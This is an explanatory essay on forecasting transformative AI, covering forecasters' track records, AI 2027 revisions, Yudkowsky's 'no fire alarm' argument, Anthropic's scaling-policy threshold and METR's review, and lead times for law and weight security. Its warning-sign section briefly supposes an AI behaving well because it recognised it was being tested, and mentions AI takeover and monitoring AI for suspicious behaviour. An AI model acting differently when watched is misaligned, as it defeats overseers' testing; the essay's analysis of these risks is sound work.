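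Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't beat that rule. This is partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which a simple rule predicts well.

Leaders of AI companies have instead expected advances too soon, but not by much. Todd thinks that when they predicted something within six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate. This record covers only predictions that have come due, so it doesn't show whether the same leaders are right about AGI, which most of them think is several years away.

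### The mathematics forecasts

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey as the largest of its kind at the time. More than a thousand of the researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054.

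Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He published 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, instead of an ordinary paper. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the proof and confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

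Researchers had therefore expected to wait about thirty years for something that took less than two.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and says Alpöge credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A strict reader of the survey question might say that a person and an AI solved the Riemann hypothesis together, but would still have to consider OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution and the hundreds of other open problems that AI had solved by October.

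The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did better, but it was asked an easier question, when AI would solve *or substantially help to solve* a Millennium problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The panel's central date was therefore roughly fifteen years before the survey's, though much of that difference may be because the panel's question also counted substantial help.

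The panel also disagreed a lot. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. As with Fermi's estimate, the event happening doesn't prove a 10% forecast wrong. But the forecast looks worse alongside the other misses, because well-calibrated forecasters shouldn't be surprised in the same direction on question after question.

Todd himself had given a 7% chance by December 2027. He thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions whose answers are known, like those in FrontierMath, and having a new idea, a reasonable worry that many mathematicians shared. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". But picking out Schmidt afterwards is no better than picking out Wilbur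 Wright, because with enough people making forecasts, someone will have been right.

Individual abilities can be hard to predict even when overall progress is steady. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, which language models became good at quite suddenly when people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. If the jumps are common, forecasts of a single ability should miss by more than forecasts of an average across many abilities.

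### Where progress was slower than expected

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. The AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

AI has also progressed more slowly at practical work than at mathematics. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores its author's ten predictions from January, two in each of five fields. Each pair has one task that AI was thought to have about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance.

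By mid-August, AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster overall than one forecaster had predicted, with mathematics far ahead and logistics roughly on schedule. AI had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game. It was unclear whether an AI agent could organise a children's birthday party by itself. It plainly couldn't organise a wedding for a hundred guests, and the forecaster thinks someone would have sold that service if it worked.

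The author doesn't think this requires a matching change in forecasts of more extreme events. The ten tasks had to be easy to specify, as benchmark tasks do, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Forecasters' errors on FrontierMath may therefore be larger than their errors about AI that could run a laboratory or a government department.

### AI 2027 and its authors

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have made enough dated predictions for us to track how their views have changed. According to the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, when the forecasters published *AI 2027*, they expected a superhuman coder to arrive about a year and a half later than it does in the story.

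*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the pace of progress on each measure and estimated that progress overall was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They had predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

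Some of these comparisons are hard to interpret. Progress on METR's time horizon was 1.04 times the predicted pace against a typical run of the group's model, but 0.66 times against its published curve, which contained an error. The scenario also looked too fast on how much AI speeds up research, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the initial speedup.

By August the AI Futures Project had more data and raised its estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Some of the scenario had not happened, though. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and leading American companies weren't secure against the kinds of attackers that the scenario said they could stop by then.

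The forecasters' own medians went later and then came back:

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The rows do not all refer to the same milestone. Those from the start of 2026 to August are for the automated coder, and those for April 2025 are for somewhat more capable systems. The last row is for a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder still to achieve, so the final change is larger than it looks.

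Much of the move to later dates came from correcting the model. According to 80,000 Hours, the group had forgotten to account for researchers using up the easy improvements, and correcting this pushed their dates back by one to two years.

Metaculus users also moved their date for AGI later during 2025, from July 2031 to November 2033. They had good reasons. Models trained to reason about mathematics and code hadn't become much better at booking flights. More than two-thirds of the models' improvement came from letting them think for longer, and companies couldn't afford to keep increasing thinking time at that rate. Many analysts therefore expected slower progress in 2026. 80,000 Hours, which described these arguments, warned that they might be wrong because AI companies had always found something else to scale up when one method reached its limits.

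AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that METR's time horizon was growing faster than the group had assumed, doubling about every four months by Kokotajlo's new estimate instead of every five and a half. New coding models also impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

The last revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic in November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later, which in August they had considered very unlikely. Nine months earlier, they had thought events were moving at two-thirds of the scenario's speed.

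In August Lifland was glad he had distrusted the group's original model. It had forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, and he had moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unnoticed mistakes. By November that adjustment seemed too small. But no one has built an automated coder or a superhuman researcher yet, so these revisions are changes of mind rather than scored errors. The group may well move its dates later again.

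### Should forecasts be earlier, or only wider?

Researchers' forecasts have moved earlier. AI Impacts surveys asked when machines would outperform people at every task, and the median answer went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Sarma and colleagues suggest that this may only be the old habit of placing AGI fifteen to twenty-five years away. The 2047 date fits that habit because it was 24 years away, but the 2061 date was 45 years away, which is too far to fit.

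A careful forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expects to have an earlier date next month should adopt it now. So a run of changes in one direction suggests that people are responding to the evidence too slowly. Three surveys with different respondents each time are only weak evidence of this.

The many misses on benchmarks and revenue are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they aren't independent of one another. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes of the four AI questions chances of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the questions were unrelated, the chance of all four outcomes happening would be about one in 32,000, and we would have to conclude that these forecasters were very bad at predicting AI. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If they depended on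 nothing else, the chance of all four could be as high as 2.3%, or one in 43. The forecasters still did badly, but their misses are much closer to one mistake than to four.

Asking more people helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose each forecaster is typically wrong by five years. If their errors are unrelated, the average of a hundred forecasts will typically be wrong by only six months. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, the average will still be wrong by about three and a half years, and asking a thousand people will hardly improve it. The revised forecasts that Mowshowitz collected in November have this weakness, since most were responses to the same METR assessment.

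So whether someone should move their forecast earlier depends on what it already includes. A person who relies on the 2023 survey, or who assumed in 2025 that progress was about to slow down, has good reason to move it. Someone who did so in November because of METR's findings shouldn't do it again because past forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. Their new forecast already includes that faster pace.

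Nearly every forecaster has reason to give a wider range of dates. The AI Futures Project moved its dates by two years or more in both directions within twenty months, and the researchers' estimate for mathematics was wrong by 28 years. Even the forecasters with the best recent scores may not be the most reliable about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risks.

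The two changes have different effects. Suppose a forecaster's median for transformative AI is ten years away, with the log-spread of 1.0 used earlier. They could widen the spread to 1.3 and leave the median alone. Or they could assume that AI will go on moving 40% faster than they had expected, in line with the ten predictions for 2026, which brings the median down to about seven years:

| Forecast | Chance of arrival within 5 years | Chance of arrival after 20 years |
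|---|---|---|
| Original | 24% | 24% |
| Wider spread, same median | 30% | 30% |
| Earlier median, same spread | 36% | 15% |

A forecaster who either widens the range or moves it earlier assigns a higher probability to transformative AI arriving within five years. Only widening the range also raises the probability of late dates, while moving it earlier lowers that probability.

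## Would there be a warning in time to act?

An unknown date would matter much less if a clear sign came well before transformative AI did. People could wait for the sign and still finish their safeguards in time. In his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, argued that no such sign will come.

A ringing fire alarm is weak evidence of a fire. Yudkowsky couldn't remember an alarm ever making him leave a building when there was a real fire. Smoke from under a door is stronger evidence, but people often sit and watch it, whereas they get up when an alarm rings. He explains the difference by *common knowledge*. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving.

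He expected many signs that AGI was approaching but no clear alarm, because someone can always dispute what a sign means. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that a computer could play chess without general intelligence. AlphaGo's victories at Go worried him more, since its methods were more general. But we have no other civilisations' histories to show how many years usually pass between winning at Go and building AGI. Many researchers say they will believe AGI is near once they can see how to build it with their present tools, or once their own work stops feeling hard. Neither is likely to happen until the last moment, except perhaps inside the leading team, and most experts don't work there.

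At one conference, a panel of famous researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. AI was getting 50 to 60% of them right, and the researcher felt confident that it wouldn't reach 80 or 90% in two years. That forecast held, but by the end of 2019 the best language models scored about 90%.

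Yudkowsky also offers a test for anyone who finds the date too uncertain to act on. Suppose you think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years. Imagine that everyone else accepts the same figure and agrees that it justifies a particular policy. If supporting the policy then feels much easier, you were held back by fear of being the only supporter, since the date is just as uncertain in the imagined world.

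### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky draws on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Columbia University students expecting an interview about life at a city university were filling in a questionnaire in a waiting room when smoke began to puff through a vent in the wall. Within about four minutes, it was thick enough to blur their vision and make breathing unpleasant. The psychologists watched through one-way glass and ended the session for anyone who hadn't reported the smoke within six minutes of noticing it.

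| Who was in the room | People tested | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 24 | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students | 24, in 8 groups | Someone in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

Students who were alone failed to report the smoke 25% of the time. If three such students had acted independently, all three would have failed only 0.25³ = 1.6% of the time, so about 98% of the groups should have reported it. Thickening smoke didn't help much either, as only one of the 24 students in groups reported it during the first four minutes.

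Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look panicky, so each student tries to seem calm while glancing at others who are doing the same. But when Latané and Darley interviewed the students who had stayed put, most said they had decided there wasn't a fire. They had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. If we believe them, they had treated other people's calm as evidence that nothing was wrong, and weren't hiding their fear. People don't always know their own motives, though, so embarrassment may have mattered too.

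The two explanations suggest different remedies in the case of AI. People who privately think AI is dangerous but are afraid to say so need to see that saying it is acceptable, and a letter signed by respected scientists might show them that. People who infer from everyone's calm that the danger is small need better evidence.

Eight groups and ten individuals are a small sample, but later studies have mostly found that people are slower to help when others are present. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined decades of such experiments and found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) watched security-camera recordings of 219 public fights and arguments in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. So a crowd can respond quickly to a danger that everyone recognises.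 The danger from AI is more like the smoke, because people can still disagree about whether it is real.

### Do people need an alarm?

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubts that the experiment and the metaphor support as much as he concludes from them. Real alarms get people out of buildings partly by giving them social permission to leave, but also because they are loud and unpleasant, they provide some evidence of a fire, and the people in charge have told everyone to leave when they hear one. Most dangers have no such alarm, and people still deal with many of them. Grace thinks that fear of looking foolish is one of several obstacles and can weaken gradually as more people speak openly.

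Some people acted on early warnings about the ozone layer, while others waited for clearer evidence. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans could destroy the layer. The United States banned most of these sprays in 1978, when the evidence was still in dispute. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica only in 1985, and governments agreed on an international treaty two years later. Fortunately, the ozone layer was thinning slowly enough for this later response to work.

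How people respond to a warning also depends on how much they would lose by acting on it. Leaving a building takes ten minutes, so it makes sense to leave even if 99 fire alarms out of 100 are false. Halting a company's most valuable research costs billions of dollars, so its managers will want much stronger evidence, which will probably come later. This is a reason to respond to early, doubtful signs with cheap measures, instead of waiting for evidence that justifies the most expensive one.

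Paul Christiano gave a different reason for hope in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that also changes the world. Many companies are trying to make AI useful, so they are unlikely to leave a large gain for one of them to make all at once. Critics point to evolution, where a fairly small change separated people from chimpanzees but gave people control of the planet. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers select for usefulness all the time.

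He defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, which would be hard to overlook.

AI's abilities have since improved in many steps, as Christiano expected, but there has been no similar warning from economic growth. If AI overtook the best human researchers in 2027, world output would still be growing at roughly its usual rate. Christiano's four-year doubling of world output might come before any one-year doubling, but only after AI had become able to take control. Gradual progress can also be fast. Christiano said in November that an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months if development continued at its present pace.

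### From a first sign to a response

Whether or not anyone calls it an alarm, a warning is useful only if several things happen in order:

1. *A sign exists.* AI could become dangerous without first doing anything unusual, or it could behave well because it recognised that people were testing it.
2. *Someone measures it.* Tests tell researchers little once AI passes nearly all of them, and a change in the pace of progress takes months to show.
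3. *Outsiders see it.* Companies may keep the evidence secret, sometimes for good reasons.
4. *People agree on what it means.* Experts can explain the same numbers in different ways.
5. *They act.* Someone needs both the authority to respond and the willingness to bear the cost, even if competitors carry on.
6. *Time remains.* A response can come too late even if everything else worked.

The delays between a warning and a response add up. Suppose a sign appears 24 months before transformative AI. Researchers take six months to measure it, publication takes three, experts argue for three, and a government needs six to pass a law. The law comes into force six months before AI arrives. Now suppose progress is twice as fast, and the same sign appears only 12 months ahead. If the response still takes 18 months, the law comes into force six months after AI arrives. Faster progress therefore brings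 AI sooner and also leaves people less time to respond to any given sign.

A change of pace takes months to detect because its early effect is small compared with the error in the measurements. Suppose a company's models usually gain 10 points a year on some index, and each new score could easily be 3 points too high or too low. If the pace doubles, the newest model will be only 2.5 points above the old trend after three months, which could be chance. After nine months it will be 7.5 points above, which is much harder to dismiss, but by then the company will have been working at the faster pace for most of a year.

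### A warning threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains something close to an alarm set in advance. It describes a threshold at which AI has automated so much research that stronger safeguards are needed. Anthropic's models can meet this threshold in either of two ways.

One is the ability to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect its models to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. They must also improve twice as fast as the fastest pace they sustained over at least three generations without such help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial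 part of the doubling, and continued progress must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to improve threefold a year, the combined gain was ninefold. At double the pace, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

The words "or expect" matter because test scores would prove the doubling only months after it happened. A company that acts on its expectations can respond earlier, but outsiders can't easily check what it expects.

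Anthropic needed a measure of this kind partly because the more direct tests were becoming less useful. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that by February Anthropic's models had mastered most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge what its models could do.

METR was also running short of tasks hard enough to test new models. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, so its estimates became unstable above that length. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions,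 and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR judged the results consistent with progress roughly on trend, and thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

### The August report and METR's review

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August, covering February to July. It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was noticeably less sure than before because its best tests had become too easy. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse, so a company can evidently overlook a problem in its own systems for most of a year.

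According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said it saw signs of acceleration. It had an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos and didn't plan to release it, but it wasn't slowing AI development overall.

The public version put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two, and the private central estimate was only just below two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic privately thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Both phrases fit METR's figure of 1.97, but a reader would take only "roughly two" to mean that the warning might already have come.

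METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026, alongside a wider assessment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

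"Plausible" is weaker than "probable". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the early warning threshold by July. Crossing it would also not mean that a catastrophe was close. Anthropic set the threshold so that it could strengthen its safeguards while the risk was still low, and METR thought the risk was low. If the models did cross it in July, the warning sign existed at a good time. METR began to examine Anthropic's data in August, but the public did not learn about it until November.

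Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks. Zinner compared successive versions of its prospectus and found that its account changed twice in about two weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Date of the models that METR later reviewed |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes its risk report, with acceleration below a factor of two |
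| 26 October | Its prospectus warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review and its wider assessment |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, hasn't met the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
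| 10 November | It tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expects of future models |

The last two entries don't contradict each other, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where Anthropic's research is heading. But a reader who saw only the first would have been reassured. Anthropic reported the decision in an amendment to a financial document, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Unlike a fire alarm, a warning published this way doesn't reach everyone at once.

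### What outsiders could see

METR learned far more than the public did, because Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees got access to them. Those dates matter because a company can use a model for months to help develop its successor before the public knows the model exists, and may never release it. METR worked from records and interviews, and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

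Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry for anyone who fears a race. It also means that the strongest evidence of danger may be the most dangerous to publish, so secrecy could get worse as AI becomes more capable.

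Anthropic doesn't always use its power to censor. It could have vetoed publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. However, the three METR researchers relied solely on the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Outsiders learned most about Anthropic's acceleration when METR had deeper access, but Anthropic also had more to redact then.

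Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. Without it, outsiders would have had to rely on released models, whose scores could look like a single jump at Mythos. METR's assessment also covered only one company. Another could reach the same point without outsiders finding out, and a voluntary rule would give no warning about companies that chose not to follow it.

### Did people agree, and did they act?

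METR's staff didn't all agree that the pace had roughly doubled, and Anthropic's employees had no consensus on how much of the change came from AI. Cotra read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold. She called it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

Mowshowitz thought the acceleration had been obvious and was surprised that it surprised so many others, including METR. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for another model, Claude Opus 5.5. There had been warning signs for some time, and well-informed people had disagreed about how strong they were.

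The news did reach the public. AP (2026) reported METR's finding on the day it appeared, and within a week many forecasters had moved their predicted dates earlier. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full evidence, and Mowshowitz endorsed the idea.

When the threshold is reached, Anthropic's policy is to pursue ambitious security projects against the world's best-equipped attackers, test its models' alignment systematically, and record all critical AI development, using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI. It also aims to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. None of these plans requires it to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that an earlier version of the policy included a commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates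 its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those measures alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

This may be true, but it makes a warning less likely to lead to action. Because Anthropic's strictest response depends on what its competitors do, even a clear warning sign inside one company may not be enough to trigger it.

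Anthropic did take a costly step on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It isn't clear how much METR's review influenced the decision, since Anthropic had seen its own data long before. A pause on releases protects the public from misuse of new models, but it doesn't by itself prevent a company from using those models to build better ones, which is the process METR had warned about.

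Yudkowsky was therefore right about a lot. The sign was open to argument, the people closest to it saw it first, and it didn't produce the agreement that a fire alarm does. METR's assessment doesn't contradict his literal claim, that no unmistakable sign would come before a working AGI, because the assessment wasn't unmistakable.

He was wrong to expect that the heads of major AI companies would still be mocking the danger near the end. In September Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down. Several people and at least one company also changed course in November because of disputed evidence, which supports Grace's view that action doesn't have to wait for a perfect warning. But most of those who reacted fastest were already worried, so we can't conclude that a warning would move everyone else to act.

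METR's warning could also turn out to be a false alarm. If Anthropic's progress slows in 2027 because the company had only been catching up with its rivals, people will be less inclined to believe the next warning. But a false alarm would not prove that METR was wrong to publish.

### How much time was left?

If Anthropic's models did cross the threshold by 15 July, the public first heard about it 16 weeks later. How much that delay matters depends on when AI will overtake the best human researchers or do something more dangerous.

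| If the milestone arrives | Time left on 5 November 2026 | Share of the time since 15 July already gone |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 8 weeks | 66% |
| Middle of 2027 | 8 months | 32% |
| End of 2027 | 14 months | 21% |
| Middle of 2038 | Nearly 12 years | 3% |

The 2027 rows fit the AI Futures Project's forecasts from that month. In Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which Mowshowitz quotes, AI leads the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps automates nearly all of it by the end of the year. The last row is close to Toby Ord's median date for transformative AI. If transformative AI arrives around then, METR's warning was extremely early, and 16 weeks hardly mattered.

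People who waited for stronger evidence lost much of the time they thought they had. In August, a reader who trusted Daniel Kokotajlo's even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 might have planned on having more than two years. By 10 November, the group thought one would probably arrive in 2027. In three months the expected wait had shrunk by more than a year, because the evidence for hurrying was also evidence that less time remained than people had thought.

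Earlier warnings would have left more time, but they were less convincing. In May 2026, X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* reported Jack Clark's forecast, which ran to the end of 2028, more than two and a half years away. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quoted Anthropic's mid-2026 statement that an effective slowdown would probably be good if it were possible, and argued that the company had still understated the risks. Until METR had examined the data, other readers could dismiss such statements as hype from a company that was raising money.

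Fourteen months may be enough to tighten security, record what AI systems do inside companies and delay some releases. But to finish a five-year task by the end of 2027, people would have had to start at the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost four years before METR's warning.

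## How long does preparation take, and does slow adoption add time?

The five-year task was an example. People have several jobs to finish before transformative AI arrives, including passing laws, protecting the most capable models from theft, and learning how to align AI that is smarter than its makers. They can work on these at the same time, so the required preparation time (L) is the time the slowest essential job takes.

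### Passing a law

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as AI that sorts job applicants, marks exams or controls a lift's safety equipment. It requires companies to assess the risks of these systems, keep records and make sure that people can oversee them, but these duties still don't apply more than five and a half years after the proposal.

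| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | – |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices begin to apply | 3 years 9 months |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models begin to apply | 4 years 3 months |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to uses such as hiring and education | 6 years 7 months |
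| August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI built into regulated products | 7 years 3 months |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the August 2026 deadline. The dates were postponed partly because European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies would use to show that they comply.

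The technology also changed during the negotiations. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after the proposal, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models.

Lawmakers can move faster on a narrow subject. The same amendment bans AI apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025. A law to keep superhuman AI under control would probably take longer, because it would need tests, standards and inspectors that don't exist yet. The high-risk duties mostly address careless or unfair uses of AI, so a company could comply with all of them and still lose control of a much more capable system.

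### Protecting the models from theft

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's restrictions, at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) drew on interviews with more than thirty experts to define five security levels:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
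| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and a company's own employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation |

SL5 would keep the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, behind eight independent layers of security. In 2024 RAND said that this was not yet possible, that it would probably need help from national security agencies, and that some of the work might take years. The experts disagreed most about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

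The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft of the requirements. The requirements are meant to protect against attackers comparable to a thousand experts who spend years and up to a billion dollars on one operation. The draft concentrates on measures that a company can't add at short notice, such as buildings that block electronic eavesdropping and chips that protect a model even when someone has taken over the computer around them. Chip makers need years to develop such features, so AI companies have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

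If the Task Force succeeds, a lab should be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. Full protection would then arrive between 2028 and mid-2030, four to six years after RAND defined SL5. The group may miss these target dates. Thiergart and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data, and that private companies may be unable to vet their staff thoroughly enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that only governments can provide some of what SL5 needs, such as counterintelligence, and that companies have too little reason to pay for the rest because most of the benefit goes to society.

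In her talk *Security*, Thiergart says that labs don't publish their position on this scale, and that some model weights were still on researchers' laptops. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo looked instead at what companies had promised in their 2025 policies, which may have become stricter since. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI hadn't committed to any particular level for a similar danger. Nevo, who also led the RAND study, thought that even if America's security depended on it tomorrow, protecting AI from hostile states would still be years away. He proposed a crash programme led by the White House, with secure data centres that would cost tens of billions of dollars.

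Securing the weights wouldn't protect the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can give away a valuable training method in a brief conversation.

Thiergart and her colleagues wrote their standard mainly for a lab that is close to fully automating its AI research. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If OpenAI is right, such a lab may need SL5 before the protection is ready.

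### Research that more people can't speed up

More money and staff would help with chips and buildings, but may do less for alignment research. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains why in *A note about differential technological development*. Some research is *parallel*, meaning different people can do the pieces at the same time, but other research is *serial*, meaning each step depends on the one before.

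Soares imagines that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help.

Ten researchers would need about a century to do all of it. Forty could finish in 25 years if four spent the whole time on the long pieces and the other 36 did five short pieces each. Four thousand would still need 25 years, because extra researchers wouldn't make the long pieces go faster.

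If AGI is 26 years away, the forty researchers will finish with a year to spare. Soares uses this example to criticise people who make AI more capable so that they can study it. Suppose they complete all 900 years of parallel research, but their work brings AGI forward by two years. AGI will then arrive a year before the long pieces are finished.

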